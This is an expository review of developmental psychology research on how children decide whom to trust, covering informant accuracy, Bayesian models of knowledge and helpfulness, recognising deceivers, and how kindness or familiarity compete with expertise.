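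It is less clear how precisely children track what a speaker knows. In a test with another 64 children, the experimenter swapped the animal under the third cup while the puppets were away. Neither puppet could then know what was there, but 62.5% of the children said that the puppet who had spoken first knew. The children took about two seconds longer to answer this question than to say who had peeked, so Aboody and colleagues wondered whether they chose that puppet for lack of a better answer.

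So Aboody and colleagues asked a third group of children which puppet they would like to tell about the new animal. If the children thought that one puppet already knew, they should have told the other. Of the children, 42% told the puppet who had spoken first and 58% told the other, which is not reliably different from an even split. The researchers conclude that the children realised neither puppet knew. The result is consistent with this, but 64 children are too few to rule out a mild tendency to believe that the first puppet knew, and the split is in that direction.

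### Do children simply attend more to one speaker?

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has proposed a much simpler explanation of selective trust, in which the child need not form any opinion about who is reliable. As Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020) describe it in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, when a child sees a ball and a speaker says "ball", the word matches what she sees. When a speaker says "shoe" instead, the child's prediction fails. After several such failures, she pays more attention to the accurate speaker and then learns that speaker's new words better, much as she would learn more from a voice she could hear clearly.

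On this explanation, children must hear the accurate and inaccurate naming before the new word, because the naming changes what they attend to while they learn it. Schütte and colleagues therefore reversed the order. Forty-two 5-year-olds first saw two unfamiliar women disagree about which of two objects was the "Mido". Afterwards, one woman named familiar objects correctly, while the other called a baby a car and an apple a house. The experimenter then asked which object was the Mido.

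Of the 37 children who chose one object, 29 chose the one the accurate woman had picked out. When the experimenter later showed the objects on paper, without the women, 31 of 40 chose that object. The children must have remembered both claims and decided between them later. When asked why, 16 of the 29 mentioned how reliable the women had been.

The reversed order rules out a difference in attention during learning, but the children may still have come to dislike the inaccurate woman and then avoided the object she had pointed to. Schmid, Bleijlevens and colleagues (2024), in *The cognitive underpinnings and early development of children's selective trust*, used a test that helps check for this avoidance. An accurate speaker and an inaccurate one each used the word "toma" for a different plush toy. The experimenter then asked for the toma and, on another trial, for the "blicket", a word that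 neither speaker had used.

When asked for the toma, 26 of 36 five-year-olds chose the accurate speaker's toy. When asked for the blicket, 25 of the 36 chose the inaccurate speaker's toy, as if it still had no name. Children who were only avoiding that toy would have avoided it both times.

Children could also show this pattern if they learned better from the accurate speaker, so Schmid and colleagues recorded where they looked. As a group, the 5-year-olds did not look more at the accurate speaker or her objects, and the children who looked at her more while she taught the new word were no more likely to choose her toy. Looking is not quite the same as attending, but Schmid and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Sabbagh and Shafman, in which 4- and 5-year-olds evidently paid enough attention to recall what an ignorant speaker had called something, but did not accept the name.

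### Toddlers

Schmid and colleagues gave the same test to 32 two-year-olds. The children picked the right object 88% of the time when the word was familiar, but showed no sign of selective trust with new words. Asked for the toma, 12 chose the accurate speaker's toy and 17 chose the other. Asked for the blicket, 7 chose the accurate speaker's toy and 18 chose the other, so the word they heard made no reliable difference. Their eye movements showed no preference either, even though children can look towards the right toy before they are able to point to it.

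A second study tested whether the toddlers had done poorly because they had too little exposure to the speakers and words. Toddlers again did no better than chance (20 against 14 for the toma, and 16 against 17 for the blicket). In a third, two-year-olds succeeded in eye-tracking tasks that were just as demanding as word learning but did not require them to judge who was reliable. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in judging the speakers.

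Other researchers have reported selectivity at 18 to 24 months. In most of these experiments, each toddler met only one speaker, who was either always right or always wrong, and who then taught the toddler a new word. Toddlers learned the word from both kinds of speaker, but tended to do better with the accurate one. Schmid and colleagues point out that an adult who gets every name wrong is bizarre, and a bewildered toddler may learn less from anyone. That explanation is harder to apply to an experiment by Luchkina and colleagues, in which 18-month-olds met both an accurate and an inaccurate speaker and learned new words only from the accurate one.

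Two hiding games showed a clearer age difference. When two informants pointed to different places, 3-year-olds followed the accurate one, but 2-year-olds did not. The current evidence suggests that children start choosing between two people by their accuracy at about three. Toddlers learn better from accurate speakers, but it is uncertain whether this is an early form of the same ability.

### A good impression of one person

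Even if children do judge people, they may judge them crudely. *The Development of Selective Trust* (Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) reviews experiments in which 3- to 5-year-olds learned new words from a strong person rather than a weak one, and from an attractive person rather than an unattractive one. Children also expect nice people to be smart. None of this makes sense as reasoning about who knows the names of objects.

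Yet when one person was good at naming toys and another at fixing them, children of the same age asked the first for a name and took a broken toy to the second. Hermes and colleagues explain the contrast with a dual-process account, a kind of theory that psychologists also use for adult reasoning. On this account, fast, automatic processes supply a default judgment, and slower, more effortful reasoning sometimes overrides it.

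They propose two defaults. One is to trust people in general, which would explain why children often believe an inaccurate informant who is the only one around. The other is to trust whoever seems better, without considering what that person is better at. When the defaults give no clear answer, children turn to slower reasoning about particular abilities, if they have the necessary knowledge and mental resources.

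One experiment they describe gave the same children both kinds of problem. When one person was strong and the other weak, the children expected the strong one to be better at both lifting a dumbbell and naming new objects. When one was strong and the other knowledgeable, so that neither was better overall, the children matched each person to the right task. Children who were older or had better executive function (the ability to control their attention and impulses) did better on the second problem but not on the first. So the crude habit of expecting a strong person to be better at naming objects too doesn't disappear as children mature.

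This account fits the experiments with Ted and with the cups, where both puppets were always right and a general impression would not easily separate them. It fits the blindfold experiments poorly. Both speakers there were always wrong, so a general impression should not have separated them either, and the children should have started to reason. Most of the 6- and 7-year-olds could explain the blindfolded speaker's errors, which suggests they had the knowledge they needed. Hermes and colleagues could reply that the odd videos discouraged reasoning, but they would then need to say more clearly when reasoning begins.

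If all selective trust depended on a single ability to reason about minds, children who used one clue well should also use others well. Brosseau-Liard, Iannuzziello and Varin (2018) tested this in *Savvy or Haphazard?* with 176 children aged 3 to 6. In three tasks, the children had to choose informants by past accuracy, by confidence and by what the informants had seen. Performance on the three tasks was mostly uncorrelated. However, Lucas, Lewis and colleagues (2013), in *Social-cognitive processes in preschoolers' selective trust*, found that selective trust was related to understanding false beliefs among 144 Turkish, Chinese and English preschoolers. The Turkish children were the most selective. Turkish requires speakers to mark how they know what they are saying, and Lucas and colleagues think this may draw children's attention to how people know things.

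### A model of hidden knowledge and hidden helpfulness

A false statement can come from ignorance or ill will, so a child who does reason about a speaker has to work out both whether the speaker is knowledgeable and whether the speaker wants to help. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) describes mathematically how an ideal learner would do this. The learner hears a name but cannot observe either trait, so she considers every combination of the two and estimates how likely a speaker of each kind would be to say that name.

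Let *s* be the correct name, *ℓ* the name the speaker gives, *k* whether the speaker is knowledgeable and *h* whether the speaker is helpful. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

$$P(s,k,h\mid \ell)\;\propto\; P(\ell\mid s,k,h)\,P(s)\,P(k)\,P(h)$$

The last three terms are what the learner believed beforehand. If she already knows the word "spoon", *s* is fixed and she learns only about the speaker. If the object is new to her, she uses what she has learned about the speaker to work out *s*.

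The remaining term is the likelihood, the probability that a particular kind of speaker would give this name. The speaker first forms a belief *b* about the right name and then decides what to say, and the learner adds up the possibilities:

$$P(\ell\mid s,k,h)=\sum_b P(\ell\mid b,h)\,P(b\mid k,s)$$

*Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) gives the simplest version, in which each object has four possible names. A knowledgeable speaker always believes the right name, and an ignorant one believes one of the four at random. A helpful speaker says the name she believes, and an unhelpful one says one of the other three.

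A knowledgeable speaker is therefore always right if she is helpful and always wrong if she is not. An ignorant speaker is wrong three times in four, whether or not she is helpful. If she is unhelpful, she is right only when she believes a wrong name (probability 3/4) and happens to pick the right one as her lie (1/3), which gives a probability of 1/4.

Suppose a speaker calls a spoon a duck. Shafto and colleagues found that four-year-olds' choices fitted best if the children began 60% confident that a person is knowledgeable and 60% confident that she is helpful. For three-year-olds, the best-fitting figure for helpfulness was 90%. The table uses these figures and, for simplicity, treats both traits as fixed. The later columns show each starting probability multiplied by the chance of an error, with the results rescaled to add up to 100%.

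| Kind of speaker | Chance of an error | Age 4: before | Age 4: after one error | Age 3: before | Age 3: after one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable, helpful | 0 | 36% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Knowledgeable, unhelpful | 1 | 24% | 44% | 6% | 17% |
| Ignorant, helpful | 3/4 | 24% | 33% | 36% | 75% |
| Ignorant, unhelpful | 3/4 | 16% | 22% | 4% | 8% |

After the same error, the learner with the four-year-old's expectations assigns a two-in-three chance that the speaker is unhelpful, while for the learner with the three-year-old's expectations, the most likely explanation is that the speaker means well and doesn't know the word. More errors make ill will more likely, because a speaker who was guessing would sometimes be right. After four errors in a row, the first learner assigns a 65% probability that the speaker knows the names and is hiding them, while the second still assigns a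 61% probability that the speaker means well and doesn't know them.

In the table, one error rules out a knowledgeable and helpful speaker only because the traits are fixed. In the full model, a person has separate tendencies to be knowledgeable and to be helpful, and can vary from one occasion to the next. A single mistake therefore lowers the learner's opinion of the speaker, who could still be knowledgeable and helpful most of the time.

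Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four sets of results. Children chose between informants with different accuracy records, between their own teacher and a stranger, and between a majority and a dissenter. In the fourth set, they decided whether to believe a puppet they knew to be a liar. Agreement counts as evidence in the model because people who are guessing seldom agree. If three people each point to one of three objects at random, they will all choose the same one only one time in nine. For four-year-olds, the model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.82. Models of knowledge alone or helpfulness alone could not account for all four sets.

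The fit is good, but Shafto and colleagues had some freedom in producing it. They set the starting expectations about the teacher and the liar by hand, to reflect what the children had experienced or been told. When they fitted the three-year-olds' results, they kept the expectation of knowledge at the four-year-olds' value and let only the expectation of helpfulness vary. That analysis therefore could not have found a difference between the age groups in how knowledgeable they expect speakers to be.

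Eaves and Shafto later let both expectations vary across 11 studies, with participants from 8 months old to adulthood. They again found that expectations of helpfulness, but not of knowledge, changed with age. However, they fitted each of the 24 experimental conditions separately, and the best-fitting expectation that a person is knowledgeable ranged from 4% to 99%. These values vary so widely that they are hard to interpret as what children expect of people.

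A good fit also doesn't show whether children reason this way. Shafto and colleagues say they are describing the problem a learner faces and make no claim about how the brain solves it. A learner who only counts right and wrong answers, and expects people to be right, would also do much of what children do when informants have different accuracy records.

The model and the counting learner make different predictions about perceptual access. If a child knows that a speaker could not see the object, she can set the speaker's knowledge to zero for that occasion. An error then has a probability of 3/4 whether or not the speaker is helpful, so it gives the child no reason to change her opinion of the speaker. If the speaker had a clear view of a familiar object and knew its name, the error could only be deliberate. The children who forgave the monkey for misjudging the colour of an object it had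 only felt behaved as the model implies, but those who made no allowance for the speaker's blindfold did not. Eaves and Shafto left experiments on perceptual access out of their analysis because including them would have required extending the model.

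## When do children reject what they are told?

A child choosing between two speakers can go along with the one she prefers without deciding that either has said something false. When there is only one speaker, a child who doubts the claim has no other claim to accept instead. Children notice wrong names before they are two and correct false statements soon afterwards. But many three-year-olds keep acting on what an adult says even after that adult has misled them several times in a row, and in some experiments they believe an adult over what they have seen themselves.

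### Noticing a false statement

In an experiment by Koenig and Echols (2003), 16-month-olds looked longer at a person who called a familiar object by the wrong name than at one who named it correctly. They did not react this way to a loudspeaker, so infants seem to expect correct names from people in particular. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014), a review of how children learn to guard against deception, cites evidence that infants notice a mismatch between a word and an object from as early as nine months. A longer look suggests that the infant found something odd, but we can't tell from it whether she would believe that person about anything else.

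Once children can talk, they object to false statements. In *Origins of verbal logic*, Pea (1982) found that two- and three-year-olds spontaneously corrected false statements and affirmed true ones. According to Mascaro and Morin, children of around the same age start to joke by calling things by the wrong names, which they would find funny only if they had some idea that names can be wrong. Two-year-olds are also more likely to trust what someone has said if a bystander nods than if she shakes her head.

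In *Right and righteous*, Lyon, Quas and Carrick (2013) tested 104 children aged 2 to 5 and found that even the youngest reliably accepted true statements and rejected false ones. In a second study, 128 children aged 3 to 5 were good at matching true and false statements to words such as "truth", "lie" and "mistake". But they showed little awareness that "lie" implies the speaker knew the statement was false, while "mistake" implies she didn't. A three-year-old who says "that's a lie" may therefore mean only that the statement is false.

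### What the child saw and what the adult says

Four-year-olds generally trust what they have seen over what an adult tells them, even if the adult has been accurate before. In *The ontogenesis of trust* (Clément, Koenig and Harris, 2004), children heard accurate and inaccurate informants. Most of the 4-year-olds expected the accurate informant to stay accurate and trusted what that informant told them, but they ignored claims that conflicted with what they had seen. The 3-year-olds were less selective in trusting the reliable informant.

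Ma and Ganea (2010), in *Dealing with conflicting information*, tested whether children believe an adult who contradicts what they have just seen. An adult hid a toy while the child watched, then told the child that it was somewhere else. The 4- and 5-year-olds looked where they had seen the toy go, but most 3-year-olds looked where the adult said it was.

The 3-year-olds stopped deferring and trusted their eyes over the false statement if they had first found a toy by relying on what they saw, or had met an unreliable adult just once. Mascaro and Morin also cite experiments in which 3-year-olds rejected a confident speaker's claim because it contradicted what they could see or remember. So 3-year-olds can put their own observations first, but they sometimes need encouragement to do so.

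Names are harder to check than hiding places, because looking at a thing does not settle what kind of thing it is. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal became interested in children's trust when he wondered why they accept that an eel is a fish even though it looks like a snake. In one of his experiments, described in HealthDay's *Preschoolers Are Hip to Adult Errors*, an unfamiliar adult called a key-like object a "spoon". Four-year-olds accepted this about 40% of the time and often protested that it was a key.

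It is unclear whether 40% is a lot. Some deference about names is sensible, because a child who always went by appearances would never learn that an eel is a fish. But a key is unlikely to be a kind of spoon, and some of the children who accepted the name may only have been going along with the adult, like the children in *The Quest for Truth* who endorsed a claim they knew was false.

### An adult who is wrong every time

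Politeness is a less likely explanation when the child loses a prize by believing the adult. Jaswal and three students at the University of Virginia set up such a game for 3-year-olds in 2010. An adult showed the child a red and a yellow cup and hid a sticker under the red one, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They’re Told*. She told some children the sticker was under the yellow cup, and for others she silently placed an arrow on that cup. The child could look under one cup and keep the sticker if it was there. They played eight rounds, each with differently coloured cups.

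The children who saw the arrow found about 5 of the 8 stickers on average, and those who heard the adult speak found 1.4, according to Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old*. Nine of the 16 children in the second group never found one, although the adult reminded them that she had tricked them before. A child picking cups at random would have found four on average, so the children in this group were following her to the wrong cup rather than guessing.

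Jaswal concludes that children have a specific bias to believe what people tell them in words, which saves them the work of evaluating every statement. But pointing has this effect too. Mascaro and Morin describe an earlier game by Couillard and Woodward (1999) in which an adult pointed to the empty one of two bowls. The experimenter had told the child that this adult was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if the child lost. After ten rounds, the youngest children still had not learned to choose the other bowl. They did better when the adult put a marker on the empty bowl instead of pointing. In a second round of Jaswal's experiments, an adult whom the children could both see and hear deceived them more often than a voice alone did, which is hard to explain if children's trust comes only from the words.

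Perhaps children trust pointing and speech because both have been reliable for years, whereas arrows and markers are new. Mascaro and Sperber proposed a different explanation in *The pragmatic role of trust in young children’s interpretation of unfamiliar signals*. A child who learns to avoid the cup with the arrow may have stopped trusting the adult, or she may trust the adult as much as before but think the arrow means "not this one". She is unlikely to reinterpret pointing or the word "under" in this way, because she already knows what they mean.

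To tell these apart, Mascaro and Sperber had 25 children aged 3 and 4 look for a pompom in one of two boxes. The experimenter introduced a puppet as mean and said it didn't want the child to find the pompom. This puppet always put a paper marker on the empty box. After ten rounds, a nice puppet took over and used the same marker. Children who had learned to distrust the mean puppet should then have chosen the marked box. The children chose the marked box 62% of the time in the first two rounds with the mean puppet, 16% in the last two, and 20% with the nice puppet. Other children, who met only the nice puppet, chose it 62.5% of the time.

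A second experiment, which used an arrow, had less clear results. The 28 children followed the mean puppet's arrow 75% of the time at first and 50% after some feedback, then followed the nice puppet's arrow 66% of the time. The rise to 66% is what we would expect if the children distrusted the mean puppet, but it is not statistically reliable. Support for the other explanation comes mainly from the 11 children who had learned to avoid the arrow, because they kept avoiding it with the nice puppet. Mascaro and Sperber acknowledge that these children may have been acting out of habit. But habit is not distrust either, so the children in Jaswal's arrow group may have been no more sceptical of the adult than the ones who kept believing her words.

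### Believing one speaker and preferring another

Three-year-olds can follow someone who is always wrong, even though children of the same age prefer an accurate speaker to an inaccurate one. These findings are compatible because experiments with two informants measure only preference, and a child can prefer one person to another while still believing either of them alone. Experiments with one informant measure default trust, which is whether the child believes that person enough to act on what she says.

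The learner who starts by crediting each new person with eight true claims shows how this works. After the person makes *n* false claims and no true ones, the learner gives the next claim a probability of being true of

$$\frac{9}{10+n}$$

That is 90% for a stranger. After a speaker has made four errors it is still 64%, so the learner believes her if no one else offers an answer. But if a stranger offers a different answer, the learner clearly favours the stranger's. The same beliefs therefore produce credulity in an experiment with one speaker and good judgment in an experiment with two. After seven false claims in Jaswal's game, the probability would be 53%, so this learner would still look under the wrong cup in the eighth round.

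The learner stops believing a lone speaker when the speaker's errors outnumber the true claims it assumed at the start. A learner who assumed only two or three true claims for an arrow would find about five of the eight stickers, much like the children who saw the arrow. Those children had first played a game in which the arrow marked the right cup. This shows that a child can follow a misleading adult for eight rounds and still be learning from each one, but it doesn't show that children count in this way.

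Even with two informants to compare, children do not always recognize which one is knowledgeable. In an experiment by Palmquist and Jaswal (2012), which Mascaro and Morin describe, one actor hid a ball in one of four cups while another turned away. Each actor then took hold of a different cup, and three-year-olds could say which actor knew where the ball was. When the actors pointed at the cups instead, the children did no better than chance, although they remembered who had hidden the ball. Pointing apparently made even the ignorant actor seem knowledgeable.

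Mascaro and Morin think that some of this trust comes from recognising that a person is trying to communicate. Someone who deliberately offers information implies that she has something worth telling. In one study they cite, 3-year-olds were more likely to follow an unfamiliar signal, such as an arrow or a toy replica, when the adult who used it had a positive expression. The children may have taken the expression as a sign that the adult was trying to tell them something, or they may just have liked her better.

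### Why three-year-olds trust so readily

Young children may accept an adult's false claim because they can't stop themselves from believing it. Jaswal, Pérez-Edgar and colleagues (2014), in *Can’t stop believing*, studied 58 children aged two and a half to three and a half. In each of several trials, the child watched a simple event with an adult and reported what had happened. The adult then contradicted the report, and the child had to say which version was right. The children who repeatedly accepted the adult's version did worse on a separate test of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a habitual response.

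Jaswal and colleagues suggest that because believing what people say is normally the right thing to do, doubting them takes effort that some young children cannot yet manage. This resembles Gilbert's view that people believe a statement first and reject it afterwards, if at all.

Mascaro and Morin object to the idea that young children believe what they are told because they lack inhibitory control. In five studies, Heyman and colleagues found no robust link between children's inhibitory control and their ability to resist a deceiver. Three-year-olds do resist a single confident speaker in some situations, so they must have enough control for that. And when two informants disagree, children don't just believe whoever spoke last, which they would do if they were unable to resist what people tell them.

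These objections count against the idea that three-year-olds are incapable of doubt, but they are weaker against the result itself, which concerns differences between children of roughly the same age. Poor inhibitory control could help explain which three-year-olds give way to an adult who contradicts them, even if it doesn't explain why three-year-olds in general are so trusting. Mascaro and Morin accept that poor inhibitory control may contribute to individual differences.

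Another possibility is that three-year-olds do not understand that someone can assert something false. They might understand pretence, where words also differ from reality, but not that people can sincerely say or believe something false. Mascaro tested this with a hiding game in which the experimenter told three-year-olds that the informant's statement was "not true". The children rejected the statement and worked out where the object really was, but when asked what the informant had said, many wrongly recalled that he had directed them to the right place. They made no such error about which box he had touched.

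So these children could treat a statement as false when told it was, but they expected statements to be true so strongly that they misremembered one. In *Epistemology for Beginners* (2015), Mascaro and Morin call this the Optimist Epistemologist hypothesis, the view that young children understand falsity but their trust usually hides this understanding. This fits the finding by Corriveau and colleagues that three-year-olds hardly prefer an accurate woman to a neutral one, as if they took accuracy for granted.

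This optimism suits a child whose informants are mostly parents and other carers. They usually want what is good for her, and she has little choice but to depend on them. Lies are also rare compared with honest statements, and American adults report telling fewer than two a day. At around four, most children start spending more time with other children, whose interests conflict with theirs more often. Mascaro and Morin suggest that this is why children become warier. The timing fits, but it is weak evidence on its own because so much else changes at that age.

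### Recognising a deceiver

Sperber and colleagues argue that the danger in believing others comes more from their interests and dishonesty than from their incompetence. Yet children learn to deal with this danger late. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) divided this skill into three parts and found that children acquire them at different ages.

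The first part is to prefer a well-meaning speaker to a malevolent one, which children did at age three. They do not need to understand lying to do this, because a child can avoid a mean puppet's answer for the same reason she would avoid playing with it.

The second is to understand that what a liar says is false. When the experimenter called a puppet a liar, 4-year-olds understood this, but 3-year-olds still accepted what it said. The label makes the task easier, since the child only has to apply it to the statement she has just heard.

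The third ability is recognising a lie from the speaker's intentions, without anyone calling the speaker a liar. A child who hears only that a puppet does not want to help her has to work out that it may say something false. This ability appeared at around age four and improved over the next two years. Four-year-olds often believed such a puppet when five-year-olds did not.

Mascaro and Sperber conclude that the three abilities are distinct and develop separately. The tasks also differ in how many steps the child has to take, so part of the age difference could reflect how hard the tasks are to follow. But three-year-olds also miss the point of deception in familiar games. In hide-and-seek, they often announce where they are going to hide, and when seeking, they tell the others where to go or count with their eyes open. They can think about what other people see, and will avoid misbehaving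 when someone is watching, but it does not seem to occur to them that people also use words to mislead. This is consistent with the high expectation of helpfulness that best fitted three-year-olds' choices in the Bayesian model.

Suspicion that unkind people lie therefore probably doesn't explain why three-year-olds prefer kind speakers. In every round of the pompom games, the experimenter asked the children whether the puppet was mean and whether it wanted them to find the pompom. The few who kept getting this wrong were left out of the analysis. The remaining 3- and 4-year-olds knew the puppet was against them, but most still began by looking where its arrow pointed.

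## Does kindness or familiarity outweigh accuracy?

Kindness and familiarity both affect whom children believe, and at age three they often cancel out the advantage of being accurate. In *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020) ran three meta-analyses covering 51 studies and 88 experiments with children aged 3 to 6. Each meta-analysis pooled the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect.

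In the first meta-analysis, children favoured the informant who knew more, and in the second, they favoured the one with more positive social traits. Both average effects were medium to large. The third meta-analysis covered experiments in which one informant knew more but the other had better social traits. Three-year-olds did not reliably prefer the more knowledgeable informant, but 4- to 6-year-olds consistently did.

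Tong, Wang and Li (2019), in *Children's Selective Trust*, reviewed experiments on past accuracy. They report effects as *d*, which measures an effect in standard deviations (a measure of how much children differ from one another). By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For three-year-olds, the median effect in favour of the accurate informant was 0.60 when they chose whom to ask and 0.61 when they chose whose answer to accept. For four-year-olds, the medians were 0.80 and 0.96. When social traits were also a factor, the medians fell to −0.03 and −0.17, so the accurate informant had no advantage in a typical experiment.

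That looks worse for accuracy than the third meta-analysis, but the last two medians are not broken down by age, so they could hide a preference among older children. Both reviews also combine different social traits, and a child might have good reason to trust a familiar person but not a merely pleasant one.

### A familiar teacher who gets names wrong

In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris filmed two teachers from different sites of a preschool in Buffalo, New York. The children at each site knew only their own teacher. If children at both sites preferred their own teacher, it could not be because one woman was more appealing.

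The 20 three-year-olds and 21 four-year-olds first watched the teachers give different names for new objects and act out different uses for them. One teacher wore a knee pad as a hat, for example, and the other snapped it like a slingshot. Corriveau and Harris later repeated the experiment with 20 five-year-olds and two kindergarten teachers in Brookline, Massachusetts. All three age groups preferred their own teacher, who received 68% of the three-year-olds' choices, 64% of the four-year-olds' and 78% of the five-year-olds'.

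One teacher then named a spoon, a bottle, a brush and a doll correctly, and the other got all four wrong. For about half of the children, their own teacher made the mistakes. No child accepted a wrong name for these objects, even from a teacher they knew. The teachers then disagreed about four more new objects. The table gives the percentage of the time that children chose their own teacher before and after seeing how accurate she was.

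| Age | Own teacher's record | Ask: before | Ask: after | Endorse: before | Endorse: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All correct | 75% | 70% | 64% | 61% |
| 3 | All wrong | 70% | 62% | 66% | 57% |
| 4 | All correct | 68% | 93% | 63% | 93% |
| 4 | All wrong | 59% | 45% | 68% | 52% |
| 5 | All correct | 84% | 90% | 71% | 88% |
| 5 | All wrong | 76% | 20% | 79% | 15% |

Each row describes only 10 or 11 children, but the difference between the ages is large. The three-year-olds barely reacted to what they had seen. The five-year-olds stopped relying on a teacher who had been wrong. The four-year-olds were in between. They preferred neither woman after their teacher made mistakes, although four-year-olds strongly prefer an accurate stranger to an inaccurate one.

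The three-year-olds had noticed at least some of the mistakes. Straight after their own teacher got everything wrong, they correctly answered 67% of the questions about who was good at naming things. After the four new objects, they got only 27% right, which is worse than guessing, while the five-year-olds still got 90% right. Corriveau and Harris suggest that the three-year-olds misremembered what had happened because it did not fit what they expected of their teacher.

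Staying loyal to the teacher may be reasonable, because the children had presumably heard her name many things correctly before. After the stranger names four objects correctly, the earlier learner, who credits every new person with eight true claims, puts the odds that her next claim is true at 13 to 1. If the teacher had *N* true claims to her credit before making four mistakes, her odds are (*N* + 1) to 5. The learner still prefers the teacher if *N* is more than 64, and a preschool teacher could easily say that many true things in a day.

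But the five-year-olds can't have decided this way, because they also knew their teacher and still switched to the stranger. They must have given the teacher's recent mistakes more weight than a simple count would. That is sensible if a teacher who calls a spoon a duck is unlikely to be reliable for the next few minutes, however accurate she was before.

Children may also excuse mistakes made by people they know. Corriveau and Harris reminded each child of one of the mistakes and asked whether the teacher hadn't known the name or was just pretending. In each age group, 40% to 50% of children said their own teacher was pretending, compared with 20% to 30% for the unfamiliar teacher. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). Children who think their teacher was pretending have little reason to doubt her when she names another object, such as a sprinkler head.

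The Buffalo teachers rated how close they were to each child and how much conflict they had, and neither rating predicted how much the child trusted the teacher. However, neither teacher reported a distant relationship with any child, so there was little variation to measure.

Other kinds of familiarity also lose some of their influence with age. Corriveau and colleagues ran experiments in which children had to weigh a native accent against accuracy, and proposed that children rely increasingly on past reliability during the preschool years. The University of Louisville's *A matter of trust* describes a study in which 120 children saw pictures of uncommon fruits and heard about them from a popular cartoon character, such as Mickey Mouse, and from a woman introduced as a fruit expert. By age four, children could trust the expert over a character they loved.

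### A nice person who does not know

Niceness can be harder for accuracy to outweigh. In *When do children trust the expert?*, Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013) introduced preschoolers to two experts who disagreed about something only one of them had studied. When the children knew nothing else about the experts, five-year-olds sided with the relevant one more often than three-year-olds did.

Landrum and colleagues then made one expert nice and the other mean. Children liked the relevant expert's answers best when he was also nice. When he was mean, they often chose the nice man, whose expertise was irrelevant to the question. Smithsonian Magazine's *Kids Trust Nice People Over Smart People* describes the two as twins, one an expert on eagles and the other on bicycles, and reports that children believed the nicer one 70% of the time.

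That figure overstates how often niceness beat expertise, because it includes the trials in which the nicer man was also the relevant expert. If both kinds of trial were equally common, children could have averaged 70% by choosing him 85% of the time when he was the expert and 55% of the time, which is close to chance, when he was not.

Children favor kindness more clearly when they choose between a nice person with no expertise and a mean expert. Croce and Boseovski (2020), in *Trait or testimony*, report that children aged 3 to 5 preferred the nice non-expert. They describe this as one of several ways in which children give too much weight to whether an informant is kind.

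A person's good character can lead young children to overlook whether that person had any way of knowing the answer. Lane, Wellman and Gelman (2013), in *Informants' Traits Weigh Heavily in Young Children's Trust in Testimony*, tested 81 children aged 3 to 6 and 26 adults. Both children and adults preferred to ask and believe people with good traits, such as honesty. In tasks where participants also had to consider whether a person had seen the relevant information, children under five said that people with good traits were knowledgeable even when they had no access to it. Preschoolers normally know that someone has to look into a box to find out what is inside, so the person's character seems to have distracted them from something they understood.

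In a follow-up to the experiments with the experts, Johnston, Mills and Landrum (2015) tested what helps children give enough weight to competence. In the study, 187 children aged 3 to 5 heard a competent but mean person and an incompetent but nice one give different names for new objects. When the children had to judge competence from each person's past behavior, they accepted the two people's names equally often. When the experimenter instead described each person's competence with trait labels, the children favored the names given by the competent, mean person. Yale Daily News, which interviewed Johnston, reports that the children could not work out for themselves which person was accurate.

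The labels may have helped by saving the children a step. To use someone's past answers, a child has to infer that the person is competent and then predict that a competent person will be right again. Fusaro, Corriveau and Harris (2011) discuss a proposal that young children can usually do either but struggle to do one after the other. If the experimenter says who is smart, the child only has to make the prediction.

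This cannot be the whole explanation, because four-year-olds manage both steps when two strangers differ only in accuracy. Perhaps they can't when one of the strangers is also mean. The label also comes from an adult, so the children who followed it may have been trusting the experimenter more than judging the informants.

The results don't fit easily with the dual-process account, which holds that children start to reason about particular abilities when their general impressions don't clearly favor one person. A choice between a mean expert and a nice non-expert should be such a case, since each is better in one way. Hermes and colleagues could defend the account by saying that meanness worsens children's general impression of a person more than expertise improves it, so their general impressions still favor the nice man.

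Children do not always give more weight to accuracy as they get older. Marble, Boseovski and Hill (2021) describe an experiment in which a zookeeper and a motherly woman disagreed about an unfamiliar animal, one saying something positive about it and the other something negative. The 3- to 5-year-olds sided with the zookeeper more often than chance. The 6- and 7-year-olds believed whoever said the nicer thing about the animal, so they were swayed by the kindness of the claim rather than of the speaker.

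Toddlers do not necessarily favour the nicer person. Margoni et al. (2026) showed 445 Italian children, aged between 18 months and 10 years, a respected leader and a bully who used the same new word, "zaffo", for different objects. Toddlers tended to choose the bully's object, while older children and adults chose the leader's. Margoni and colleagues suggest that toddlers may have an early bias towards people whom others fear.

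### Is it a mistake to trust a kind person?

A child who believes the nice man over the mean expert may be reasoning well. Listening to an expert who wants to mislead her is worse than listening to no one, and a mean person is perhaps more likely to want to mislead her.

Whether a child should trust a mean expert over a nice man who is guessing depends on which of them is more likely to be right. Suppose that an object has four possible names, as in the simplest version of the Bayesian model. The nice man will guess correctly a quarter of the time, so the child should prefer the expert if she expects him to tell the truth more often than that, and the nice man if she doesn't. Most unpleasant adults would easily exceed that threshold, because being rude doesn't give them a reason to lie about an object's name. But a preschooler who has heard only that the expert is mean can't be sure he will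 tell the truth that often, so choosing the nice man is defensible.

Children also think that a nice person knows more, which her good intentions do not explain. The children tested by Lane and colleagues credited such a person with knowing what was in a box she had not looked into, which was a mistake however much she wanted to help. Asking children what an informant knows, as well as whom they believe, is therefore one way to tell a judgment about intentions from a general good impression.

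Asheley Landrum, who led the 2013 study, considered that children might take niceness as a sign that someone is trustworthy or competent, or might just like nice people more (Jarrett, 2013, *Young children trust kindness over expertise*). An experiment that compares a nice person with a mean one cannot separate these possibilities, because the nice person is both more likeable and more likely to be helpful.

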